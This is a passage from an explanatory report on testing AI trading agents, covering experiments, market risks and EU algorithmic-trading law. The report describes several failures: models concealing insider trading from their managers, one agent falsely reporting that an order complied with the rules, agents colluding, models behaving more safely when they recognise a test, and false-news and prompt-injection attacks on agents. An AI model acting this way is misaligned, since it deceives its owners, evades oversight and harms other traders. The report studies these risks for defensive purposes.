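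Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the experimenters supplied the role, the goal and the pressure, so the result does not show that GPT-4 formed its own intention to deceive. The harm to an owner is the same either way. But if the deception came from the prompt, good conduct under one prompt is weak evidence of good conduct under another, and a test should use the exact instructions that the agent will have in the market.

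Shkolnikov also rebuilt part of the experiment with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The messages told the model that the firm needed a much better quarter, that analysts had found no promising low- or medium-risk trades, and that the market would probably fall. The model then received the tip, and the script made the trade on its behalf. The experiment measured only how the model would answer a manager's question, such as whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model and calculated concealment as the false answer's share of their combined probability.

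In one comparison, the answer had no effect on trading gains, but concealment was still 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip. Since concealment depended on what the manager could learn from the answer, the models were not just making random errors. The wording of the question also mattered. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the honest answer was "Yes", but 8 and 1 when it was "No". A tester who asked only the second kind of question could have concluded that Qwen's concealment did not depend on what its manager knew.

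Telling the models to attribute the trade to public analysis raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a motive to conceal. A careless instruction about how to present trades could have a similar effect, even if the owner intended no deception.

The 2023 result is still good evidence that a capable model can behave this way, but it does not show how often the models that brokers connect to today would make the trade. No published rerun appears to measure this for a current frontier model.

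*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) reports a related simulation from November 2026 that invited a trading agent to collude. No agents joined in when only a memo from management warned of losses, but 20% did when the invitation also emphasised losses. A test with the memo alone would therefore have missed the collusion. The account balance would not have revealed it either, because agents that joined in during the simulation's first month earned about the same as those that refused.

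The temptation to lie also depends on what a lie can gain. In *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026), two simulated traders report their positions to a manager who cannot see their trades. In one version, their budgets depend on what they actually did, so a false report gains them nothing. In the other, the manager divides money between them according to their reports. A test of honesty could easily resemble the first version, but only the second tests whether a trader will lie for gain.

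### Newer models under trading rules

The best recent evidence on rule-breaking comes from *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Its agents traded a simulated stock for ten days, making three decisions a day, under one of five sets of rules. The rules included limits on daily price moves, bans on reselling shares bought the same day, and caps on position size. The prompt gave each agent a cautious or aggressive persona and one of three goals: good returns within the rules, maximum profit, or profit while avoiding detection. Software checked every order and blocked invalid ones, so the researchers could count attempted breaches.

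| Model | Orders rejected for any reason | Orders breaking a trading rule | Sessions with no orders | Rejected, aggressive persona | Rejected, cautious persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 42.5% | 14.6% | 3.2% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 11.5% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 17.2% | 28.8% | 9.0% |

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of trading-rule breaches, mainly because it placed orders in fewer sessions, and a session without orders counts as a session without breaches. Dividing each model's breach rate by its share of sessions with orders gives about 13% to 14% for all three models.

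All three models had more orders rejected when told to maximise profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules. An instruction to avoid detection had no consistent effect. These comparisons are only suggestive, because agents with different instructions faced different prices. The original prompts also left out information the agents needed to comply, such as how many shares they had bought that day. In a smaller comparison where agents had full information, 7.8% of Astra's orders and 12.3% of Claude Fable's were still rejected, so the missing information was probably not the main cause of the rejections.

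A model could state a rule and still break it. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a stock had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules.

Benchmarks that test judgement without any trading call for caution, because a model may recognise misconduct in a written case, or refuse a direct request for it, and still commit it while pursuing a profit target. Pandey and Rajwal, for example, tested models' ethical judgement of market-abuse cases in 2025. *FinTrust* (2025) found that all eleven models it tested fell short on fiduciary duties and disclosure. *FinSafetyBench*, by Hou, Jiang and colleagues, tests whether models refuse users' unlawful financial requests.

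Many of the breaches in the *LiveMACE* paper accounts happened because agents tried to follow the limit on how much of one asset they could hold, but added up their existing position, their new order and recent price changes incorrectly. Conversely, some of DeepSeek's compliant decisions relied on a mistaken understanding of its own account, so they are weak evidence that it would stay within the limits again.

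### Acts too rare for the test

If an agent breaks a rule with probability p at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in n of them is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so an agent with a breach rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test cases without a breach. If 100,000 accounts each gave their agents ten such opportunities a year, that rate would produce about 10,000 breaches a year.

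In *TradeGauntlet*, Claude Haiku 5.5 accidentally traded with itself in 3 of 240 sessions (1.25%) when there was no preventive check. At that rate, a tester who ran only 30 sessions would have had about a 69% chance of missing the problem.

How much a test shows about whether an agent will follow a rule depends on how many chances the agent had to break that rule. Six months of trading without an inside tip doesn't test for insider dealing, even if the agent makes thousands of trades. Three hundred rewordings of one scenario are also much less informative than 300 different scenarios, since the agent may treat all the rewordings alike.

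Shkolnikov's method can reduce the number of test runs needed. A tester with access to the model's probabilities needs only one run to spot an answer that the model would give once in a thousand runs. This works for a yes-or-no report to a manager, but would be much harder for a long sequence of trades.

The test must also use the deployed agent's sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Many settings discard unlikely answers. When Shkolnikov asked factual questions about an equipment log, the sampling settings left a false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. If the test's settings are stricter than the deployed agent's, a bad act could be impossible in the test but possible in the market.

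### How a model could recognise a trading simulation

Language models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognize tests of its alignment from transcripts and often identified their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity. In each of six models, it scored a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

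Newer models may recognise tests more often while mentioning it less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. A tester who only searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of testing would have thought awareness had declined.

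Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The same paper cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also reports that models that mention a test often behave more safely. If trading agents do the same, a simulation will make them look more obedient than they are. The bias could also go the other way, since an agent that thinks the money is pretend may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

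None of these measurements involved trading agents, and no published study appears to have measured which features of a trading simulation models notice. But some features could easily reveal a test. In the DeepSeek example above, the stock had risen 15.4% in a market that supposedly limited daily moves to 10%. Nobody could have traded at that price on a real exchange with that limit. Aliases such as "asset_0006", which keep a model from recalling a stock's history, also show that someone has prepared the data. In the insider-trading scenario, the messages rule out every ordinary way to make money just before the tip arrives, which could make the situation look contrived.

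Perfect order execution can also be a clue that the money isn't real, and an agent that kept good records could notice it. Orders always executed perfectly in the paper accounts that Barton and colleagues studied.

Some failures should carry over to the market even if the agent recognises the test. An agent that miscalculates its exposure will probably do so whether or not it thinks the money is real. Simulations are therefore better evidence of whether an agent can follow rules than of whether it will follow them when it could profit from breaking them.

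### Paper trading that looks real

A model can distinguish a paper account from a real one only through its input. If both accounts give it exactly the same text, its probability of taking each action is the same, so it cannot behave better on paper. Paper trading on current prices can meet this condition, at least for the first decision, if the harness uses the same prompt, tools and account format for both.

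The simulated and real accounts can begin to differ after the first order, because the simulated fill may not match the real one. This puts the agents in slightly different situations, and over hundreds of decisions one may reach a limit or a large loss that the other never faces. The difference may also be a clue that an account is simulated. An agent with web search or broad access to account information could find this out directly, for instance from a web address containing the word "demo".

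Paper trading at current prices rarely tempts an agent to misbehave. An agent can paper trade for a year without anyone sending it inside information. The tester can plant a tip, but that may make the test less realistic, and realism was the reason for using paper trading.

People also behave differently when money is at stake. An owner who ignored a paper account may start sending urgent instructions after a real loss, or raise the agent's trading limits after a gain. The paper test would then have measured how the agent responds to a calmer owner. Testers could reproduce some of these messages, but only the ones they anticipate.

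### Comparing conduct on paper and real accounts

Researchers could test whether good conduct carries over to real money by randomly assigning agents to paper or real-money accounts, while keeping the model version, prompt, tools, market and dates the same. They would compare how often agents tried to exceed their limits, how much leverage they chose, and whether their reports matched the order records. They could also tell only half the agents in each group which kind of account they had. Comparing the informed and uninformed agents would help separate the effect of knowing that the money is real from the effect of having orders filled in a real market.

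No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent's good conduct in a test predicts its conduct with real money. Yu and colleagues came close by comparing paper and real accounts, but they measured returns and execution rather than obedience, and included only one language model. DXRG's main analysis pooled its paper and real accounts instead of comparing them.

Naja and colleagues also pooled their paper and real trades. Their agents made only paper trades until July 20, 2026, and 483 of the 2,627 trades were real orders placed after that date. A comparison of the two periods would be hard to interpret because Bitcoin fell 20.4% in June and rose 27.6% in August. In their system, the model chose the trade, its stop and its target, and ordinary software carried out the exits. When a configuration change disabled the stops and targets for 13 days in August, the failure had nothing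 to do with whether the model followed instructions. A good experiment would therefore record model and software failures separately.

An experiment comparing agents' conduct in paper trading and with real money would take far less time than a test of their trading skill. Suppose agents break a limit at 2% of opportunities in paper trading and 4% with real money. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 1,140 opportunities in each group. If every decision is an opportunity and agents decide every four hours, 50 accounts per group would provide enough in four days. But the trial should run for several weeks, because accounts that face the same market on the same day are not independent.

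Real accounts restrict which temptations researchers can use, because it would be unlawful to give an agent real inside information and let it trade. Researchers could more safely test whether the agent obeys a rule set by the account's owner, such as a ban on trading a token that happens to be rising fast. Software could block any forbidden order in both groups and record the attempt, as in *ReguSim*. Insider dealing would still have to be tested in simulation.

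A study could also find no difference when one exists. If both groups broke the limit 2% of the time, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 1.15 percentage points either side of zero, so the true rate with real money could still be more than one and a half times the rate in paper trading.

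## What a test of one agent leaves out: manipulation, herding and collusion

Even an ideal comparison of paper and real accounts would leave out how other traders respond to an agent. The investor Paul Kedrosky described a small example on a panel in May 2026, recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). On prediction markets, people can bet on whether an official will use a particular word at a press conference. Bettors overestimated the chances of words they had heard of, so betting "no" on every word made money. About two hours after The Wall Street Journal described the pattern, many AI-written programs began making the same bet, and the opportunity disappeared. A backtest run the day before would have correctly shown a profit, but traders could no longer earn it a day later.

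A test of one agent can miss manipulation, herding and collusion. An agent can be manipulated by false news or hostile instructions that reach it through sources it trusts. Many agents can herd, meaning that similar models and data lead them to make similar trades without communicating. Unlike manipulation, herding doesn't require anyone to deceive the agents, and it often loses them money. Learning algorithms can also collude without an agreement by settling on less competitive trading, which earns all of them more at other traders' expense.

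### False news and hostile instructions

An attacker can manipulate an agent by feeding it false information or by prompt injection, which means putting instructions in the text it reads, such as an order to ignore its owner's rules. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, compared the two methods on a simple GPT-4o-mini agent that decided whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 American stocks. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. Hostile instructions succeeded 14% of the time and false information 62%. With no added text, the agent repeated its original decision in all 150 reruns, so chance does not explain the changes.

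The difference arises because the agent's owner has told it to act on news, whereas a stray order to abandon its strategy conflicts with its instructions. Two short false reports changed its decision on all 15 stocks every time. Presenting the same claim differently sometimes cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, so the agent was responding to how a report looked and had no way of checking whether it was true. The 14% figure is less reassuring for agents at brokers, because the test agent had no tools. A hostile instruction could do more harm when an agent can place orders and read its owner's accounts.

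Using a larger model helped only partly: five of the strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. None of these is a current frontier model, so the rates may differ for agents in use today. The owner's instructions also mattered. In a separate test on five stocks, false reports changed 70% of decisions when the agent was told to trade aggressively and 28% when it was told to be conservative.

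Labelling the false report as adversarial could also hide the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the report had that label, but changed it in 46% of trials when the same report appeared as an ordinary headline.

Results for teams of models varied with how the team was organized. The success rate was 9% when several analyst models reported to one that made the decision, and about 74% when the models debated each other. Wang and Saxena report that *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), a study of false social-media posts, also found that a well-chosen team structure reduces the effect.

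Manipulation may not show up in the account balance. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of repeated false reports on six stocks, in accounts with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 borrowed. False good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply, but it also increased their maximum drawdown by 7.9 percentage points. False bad news cost the accounts $309 on average. *TradeTrap* (2025) describes one agent whose Sharpe ratio fell from 4.34 to 3.20 when it read fabricated news. Another agent's returns stayed stable under fabricated news and other tampering, although the false stories still drove its decisions.

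In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Agents could make such episodes worse because many of them may react to the same report in the same way. In the two-month simulation, each false report of good news led to about $16,000 of orders in an account. If the same happened in 1,000 accounts, the orders would total about $16 million.

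### A thousand harmless orders

Suppose 1,000 agents each own 20 shares of ROAR at $50. Each holding is worth $1,000, close to the average agent account that Robinhood reported for its second quarter. If one agent sells its shares in a period when 100,000 shares change hands, its sale is 0.02% of the volume. Xue's simulator calculates market impact by multiplying an order's fraction of the volume by 0.15, so the sale lowers the price by 0.3 basis points. No test of that agent would show a problem. But if all 1,000 agents sell in the same period, their sales make up 20% of the volume, and the price falls 3% to $48.50.

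How far the price moves depends on how alike the agents are. If each one independently tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell 20 shares, most of the orders cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a formula that shows what happens between these extremes:

variance of the average trade = (1 − ρ) × σ²/N + ρ × σ²

N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's trades, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' trades. The first part shrinks as more agents join, but the second part stays the same however many there are. For the 1,000 agents, the results are as follows:

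| How the agents decide | Typical net order (shares) | Share of volume | Price move (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently (ρ = 0) | 632 | 0.6% | 9 |
| Slightly alike (ρ = 0.1) | 6,353 | 6.4% | 95 |
| All sell | 20,000 | 20% | 300 |

A correlation of 0.1 between any two agents would be hard to notice, yet it makes the crowd's typical effect ten times as large. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a market design that works well when traders make random errors may not work when they share the same errors.

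The first fall can also cause another. Suppose 500 more agents had each bought 20 shares at $50, with automatic stops 2% below that price, like the ones that would have reduced losses in DXAP. The stops all trigger at $49, and selling those 10,000 shares pushes the price down another 1.5%, to about $47.77. When many agents use the same stop, it protects each agent but adds to the losses of the others.

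The formula leaves out traders who might buy as the price falls, and ROAR is thinly traded. Retail agents' accounts are still far too small to move a large company's share price this way. Small stocks and crypto tokens are more exposed, as the rush into FEET on DX Terminal Pro suggests.

### Markets made of language models

Researchers can study groups of agents safely by letting them trade with each other in a simulation. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built such a market for a single stock, with an order book, dividends and interest on cash. A short prompt gives each agent a role, such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker. In one example, a speculator divided the expected dividend of $1.40 by the 5% interest rate to value the share at $28. The share was trading at $29, so the agent offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

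The agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money. Depending on the mix of roles, the price either moved towards the stock's underlying value or formed a bubble. Lopez-Lira also found that the design of the prompts could produce correlated trading and instability, and warned that agents built on similar models might react alike. Owners can therefore make their agents differ by giving them different instructions, but if thousands of customers copy the same popular prompt, their agents could trade alike. The markets were small, with 20 agents in the standard version and six in a test for bubbles, so they cannot show how large these effects would be on an exchange. *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends treating such simulations as a source of hypotheses.

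Ross and colleagues measured how similarly seven models traded in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that reflected the gap between the price and the stock's fair value, then compared the remainder. Averaging over more models could reduce the variance of this remainder from 0.021 to no lower than about 0.010, which implies a correlation of roughly one half between models. More capable models tended to be more alike. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies.

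This probably overstates how alike individual agents would be. The researchers averaged five answers from each model per scenario, which removes some of the randomness that would make agents differ. The remainder also includes reasonable reactions to facts that every model saw, such as a recent price trend. And seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs, which is little evidence for a general link with capability. But other work also suggests that agents would be alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

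Agents that trade alike can also make prices more accurate. When Ross and colleagues gave agents an estimate of fair value in a simulated market, the price stayed closer to that value as language models replaced traders who acted at random. The effect reversed when every agent read commentary claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only language-model traders, the price was then five to seven times as far from fair value as with only random traders. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the result may be partly due to agents following instructions. The simulation also had no well-informed trader who could profit by correcting the price, as a real exchange might.

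### What could keep agents different

Agents that share a model may still have different owners, goals and time horizons. An agent that rebalances a pension every quarter has no reason to join an hour-long rush to buy or sell. On the Atlanta Fed panel, Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, made a similar argument about data. A single online marketplace offers more than 4,000 data sets, and funds that feed different data into the same algorithm will get different signals. Foucault added that he had not researched herding. His argument probably applies better to hedge funds than to retail customers, whose agents are more likely to read the same prices and headlines.

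Some experiments provide evidence against herding among language-model agents. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that different agents often made different decisions in identical market conditions. In DXRG's replay test, a single model often changed its trade when asked the same question again. Hansen and Lee (2025), as reported in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), used language models to repeat a herding experiment first run with finance professionals. The models followed their own private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which participants follow the crowd against their own information, made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

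This is good evidence that language models are less inclined than people to copy other traders. But the 1,000 agents selling ROAR may sell together without copying anyone, because they all read the same headline. Relying on their own information would not prevent this if they all had the same information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings in their prompts.

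DX Terminal Pro is a useful test of the argument because the agents' owners chose their own strategies and settings. Almost half the accounts still joined the rush into FEET. But the agents shared one model and a similar timetable, which removed two possible sources of variety. Hariom Tatsat, a risk director at Barclays, suggested on the Atlanta Fed panel that using models from several companies would reduce herding. Ross and colleagues' results suggest this would help less than one might expect. Kedrosky was more pessimistic and described a simulation in which AI traders with only about 6% of the market were enough to make it move in unison. He gave few details, so it is hard to judge how much weight the simulation deserves.

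Brokers' order records could settle much of the disagreement. A broker could count how many agents bought or sold the same stock in the same minute and compare this with the number expected if they had decided independently. It could make the same comparison for human customers with similar accounts. The records would have to include periods when prices fell suddenly, because agents that trade differently in a quiet week may still react alike to alarming news. None of the studies that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reviewed applied a standard measure of herding to agents trading in a live market, or recorded coordination between agents at different firms.

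### Collusion without an agreement

Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $50 is really worth $62. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| | A buys | B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $58.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $56.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Only B holds back | 450 | 300 | $57.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

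When two trading agents are buying an underpriced share, both earn more if they both buy less, but each could earn still more by buying extra while the other limits its purchases. Buying less also leaves the price further below the share's real value, so whoever sells to them gets less.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a more complex version of this problem. A few informed traders knew the asset's value and traded repeatedly alongside a market maker, traders who acted at random, and investors who ignored new information. Each informed trader used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. The algorithms could not communicate, and the only information they received was the previous period's price and asset value. They still learned to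 trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing.

The algorithms learned to collude in two ways. One was a form of punishment, which they learned when there was little random trading and prices were inefficient. If the price moved too far from its usual level, they all traded aggressively, which cut everyone's profit and made abandoning the collusion less attractive.

When trading was more random or prices were more efficient, a flaw in the learning process had a similar effect. If an aggressive trade loses money because other traders' random orders happen to be unfavourable, the algorithm stops making such trades, so it never gets the results that would correct its low estimate of their value. If an aggressive trade makes money by luck, the algorithm keeps repeating it, and later results eventually correct the estimate. Over time, this leaves mostly cautious strategies.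 Dou and colleagues call it collusion through "artificial stupidity".

All the algorithms in the simulations were identical. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein explains that this similarity makes collusion easier but isn't necessary for it. Who loses money depends on how the collusion arises. When the algorithms use punishment, they profit mainly from investors who ignore new information, which could include retail customers who trade on chart patterns. When the collusion results from the flawed learning, they profit mainly from the random traders.

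Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while by the study's own account there was no agreement, communication or intent. This objection to the word is reasonable and could matter in court, but it does not change the economic harm, because a seller in the example receives $56 instead of $58 whether or not the buyers communicated.

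The results may not apply to language models. Dou and colleagues describe their study as a qualitative proof of concept, and their algorithms learn by updating estimates over a long series of trades. The model behind a typical trading agent does not change as it trades, so the flawed learning could not occur in the same way. An agent's memory file might have a similar effect if the agent recorded that a large trade had lost money and avoided large trades from then on.

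The punishment strategy could carry over more easily to language models, because their training text already includes accounts of price wars and retaliation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments in which Fish and colleagues had language models set the prices of goods. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without the long training that earlier pricing algorithms often needed. But a shop can see its rival's price, while a trader on a large exchange usually sees only the combined effect of many anonymous orders.

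Collusion is also easier when there are few informed traders. A retail customer with no private information has nothing to gain from trading less aggressively. Collusion is more plausible among a handful of large firms whose agents trade the same illiquid asset. Nobody appears to have repeated Dou and colleagues' experiment with language models.

### The Dutch regulator's report

*AI in Capital Markets*, an April 2026 report by the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), discusses manipulation, herding and collusion, and ranks eight risks by likelihood and potential impact. Three of the risks affect every stage of trading: poisoned data, AI agents that act autonomously, and a market that relies on a few firms, similar models and shared data. The other five concern particular stages and include self-learning algorithms that drift into manipulation or tacit collusion, and algorithms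 that detect large investors' orders and trade ahead of them. The ranking reflects the regulator's judgement and is not an estimate from trading data.

AFM's main concern is how models interact. Even if each firm follows good practice, their models can amplify one another's reactions in ways no firm foresees. AFM's *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026), a summary of the report, adds that one fake news story could "theoretically" set off hundreds of algorithms within seconds.

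The report's closest real example is from April 2025, when an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, which then disappeared. AFM blames a feedback loop that included trading models, but it does not separate their trades from those of people, so the example doesn't show how much AI contributed.

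AFM calls its study exploratory and describes fully autonomous trading by AI agents as uncommon, so much of what it says about them is hypothetical. For now, it recommends testing whether models react the same way under stress, and it asks whether supervisors need new powers to act when interactions between models disrupt a market. A firm can run such a test on its own algorithms, but it cannot see which models its competitors use or what instructions those models have. A supervisor or an exchange would probably have to organise a test of how all the firms' models react together.

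## Whether an agent counts as algorithmic trading, and who answers for it

A supervisor can demand a test only from someone who is legally responsible for the agent. In the European Union, that responsibility depends largely on whether the agent's activity counts as algorithmic trading, a category that lawmakers created before language models could trade. Firms that engage in algorithmic trading must test their systems, check orders before they reach the market and monitor their trading in real time.

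### The European definition

MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in securities and derivatives, defines trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention (quoted in European Securities and Markets Authority [ESMA], 2022). These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards.

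The most recent guidance on this definition is ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). In ESMA's view, a trade is algorithmic if software determines even one parameter, such as the quantity, even if people choose everything else and a trader has to approve each order. Software falls outside the definition only if it determines no parameter, like a program that only forwards orders to an exchange or tells a trader about an opportunity.

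ESMA (2026) called the briefing a "nonbinding convergence tool" when announcing it, and national regulators don't have to explain why they depart from it. A firm could therefore dispute ESMA's view in court. It could plausibly argue that trading isn't algorithmic when a trader reads and edits each order and rejects some, because the trader intervenes a good deal. ESMA would still call such trading algorithmic.

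But the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), which is binding, supports ESMA. Under its Article 18, human intervention counts as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders "according to pre-determined parameters". This applies even if a person gives approval at the end.

The phrase about pre-determined parameters fits language models badly. A rule to buy after a 2% fall has a parameter that someone set in advance. An agent told to sell if volatility rises dramatically has none, so its owner could argue that Article 18 does not cover it. Less predictable software would then face fewer rules, which would be odd. ESMA evidently disagrees with that reading, since it asks firms to allow for non-deterministic technology and lists generative AI among the tools that now produce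 trading signals. No court appears to have ruled on this.

The definition is also limited to trading in financial instruments, such as shares, bonds and derivatives. It excludes ordinary currency exchange that settles within about two days, and coins such as ether generally fall under a separate EU law on crypto-assets. An agent that only buys and sells ether is therefore probably not an algorithmic trader under MiFID II, however autonomous it is, but one that trades ether futures probably is.

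### Four ways of using an agent

The table applies ESMA's test to four common arrangements for trading shares.

| Arrangement | Algorithmic trading? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot suggests a share, and its user places the order | No | The user sets every parameter |
| An agent drafts an order, and its owner clicks to approve it | Usually | The agent has chosen at least one parameter |
| A fund's agent trades alone | Yes | The agent chooses all the parameters |
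| A retail customer connects an outside assistant to a broker | Usually | The test is the same as for a fund |

The chatbot is the easiest to classify. According to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), software that only informs a trader is not algorithmic trading, provided the execution is not algorithmic either. The classification is less clear if the chatbot recommends 300 shares of ROAR at no more than $49.10 and the user copies both numbers into the order form. Formally the user has set the parameters, but the chatbot chose them, and ESMA has not said whether setting or choosing them matters. The European Commission also distinguishes advice to the general public from a personal recommendation, which a firm can give over the internet. A firm whose chatbot recommends a share to suit a particular customer may therefore be giving regulated investment advice.

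When an agent drafts orders, whether they count as algorithmic trading can vary from one order to the next. The agent has nothing to decide if its owner dictates the share, quantity, price and timing, but it chooses the quantity, price and timing itself if the owner asks for "some ROAR while it's cheap". The broker may receive an identical order in both cases, so it would be safer to treat every order an agent drafts as algorithmic.

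For the fund, the difficulty is determining who must comply. The duties apply to investment firms, meaning companies that provide investment services or trade professionally, and to members of an exchange. A fund that is neither can trade through a broker's connection, and the broker then answers for the fund's compliance. A slow agent will avoid the extra rules on high-frequency trading, which begin at an average of two messages a second for one instrument, or four a second for all instruments on a trading venue. The models in Alpha Arena, for example, made a decision every two or three minutes.

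A private customer has no duties under these rules, even if their agent is trading algorithmically. Whether the broker has those duties is less clear. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2016) says that a firm is not trading algorithmically if it only passes a client's order to another firm that trades algorithmically. In the 2026 briefing, however, ESMA treats a market participant as engaged in algorithmic trading if it executes orders generated by another participant's algorithm. If only one of the two is an investment firm, ESMA holds that firm responsible.

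On a broad reading, a broker that executes an outside assistant's orders must therefore comply with the algorithmic trading rules. The broker could object that ESMA's example involves two firms, not a firm and a private customer. The broad reading seems better because otherwise nobody would be responsible for complying. However, a broker that sends its orders elsewhere for execution could still rely on the 2016 answer.

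The broker may also be trading algorithmically if it uses a smart order router, as many do. These routers choose where to send an order and can also change its timing or split it up. Under ESMA's technical advice, which appears in the online glossary entry *Direct Electronic Access (DEA)*, a broker that uses such a router is engaged in algorithmic trading even when the orders come from online customers. This makes the broker responsible for its router, though not necessarily for the assistant's decision to buy.

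### Whether an outside assistant has direct access to the market

The broker's responsibility would be much clearer if the customer had direct electronic access, which means sending orders to a market through the broker's own connection. These orders carry the broker's trading code, so they appear at the exchange as the broker's. Under Article 20 of the delegated regulation, customers do not have direct access if they cannot choose the exact fraction of a second at which they enter an order and how long it lasts within that time. The regulation's introductory notes exclude online brokerage, provided customers lack this control.

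Someone tapping a phone clearly can't control an order's timing to a fraction of a second, but software may be able to. A harness could send an order a quarter of a second after 2:30 and cancel it a fifth of a second later. ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2017) says that what matters is control over when the user sends the order, not when it reaches the exchange. It therefore rejects the argument, which a broker might make, that network delays make such precision meaningless.

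Part of the industry did not welcome this clarification. *Esma turns the screw on direct electronic access*, a Risk.net article, reports that the exchange operator Deutsche Börse had concluded that end-users of its futures exchange did not have direct access. ESMA's answer appeared to widen the definition. A chart from FIA (2022), the futures industry's trade association, treats most software connections through a broker as direct access, except when a person at the broker handles the order first. However, the chart concerns professional clients.

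An ordinary retail connection probably does not qualify as direct electronic access. The broker receives the order into its own system, checks it and decides where to send it, and the customer never uses the broker's trading code. Article 20 also excludes arrangements in which the broker's own router determines parameters other than the venue. A customer whose software connects to a broker that passes orders straight to an exchange might qualify. UK law retains the same test, as Better Regulation's *Article 20 Direct electronic access* shows.

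Brokers have a strong reason to keep retail assistants out of the direct access category, because they would otherwise have to assess every customer who uses one. Before providing direct access, a broker must assess the client on eight subjects, including their strategies, systems, trading history and ability to pay. It must also reassess each client's systems every year and sign an agreement under which the broker keeps its legal responsibility. If a client uses somebody else's trading software, the broker must ensure that the software contains order checks equivalent to those in the EU rules.

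### When the model, harness, broker and owner are separate

Suppose an EU investment firm rents a model from an American AI company, buys a harness from a startup and trades through a broker. In ESMA's view, the investment firm remains fully and solely responsible for its use of third-party algorithms. It must be able to monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent or help. The firm can meet this requirement if it controls the agent's connection to the broker, because it can then cut off the agent itself.

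The requirement to understand the agent is harder to meet. ESMA expects the firm to understand and control the design, testing and operation of the algorithms it uses, and to explain how AI affects their decisions. Nobody, including the company that trained it, can fully explain why a large language model chose a particular trade. If supervisors applied this expectation literally, they would rule out language models. They may instead accept a clear account of what the agent can see and do, along with evidence of how it behaves.

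ESMA allows a firm to rely on a supplier's contractual promises for technical requirements the firm cannot meet itself, although the firm still answers to the regulator. A startup selling a trading harness might make such promises, but an AI company that sells the same model to millions of people has less reason to. The firm also needs to know when the model changes, because ESMA counts retraining a component or replacing a supplier as a material change, which calls for new tests.

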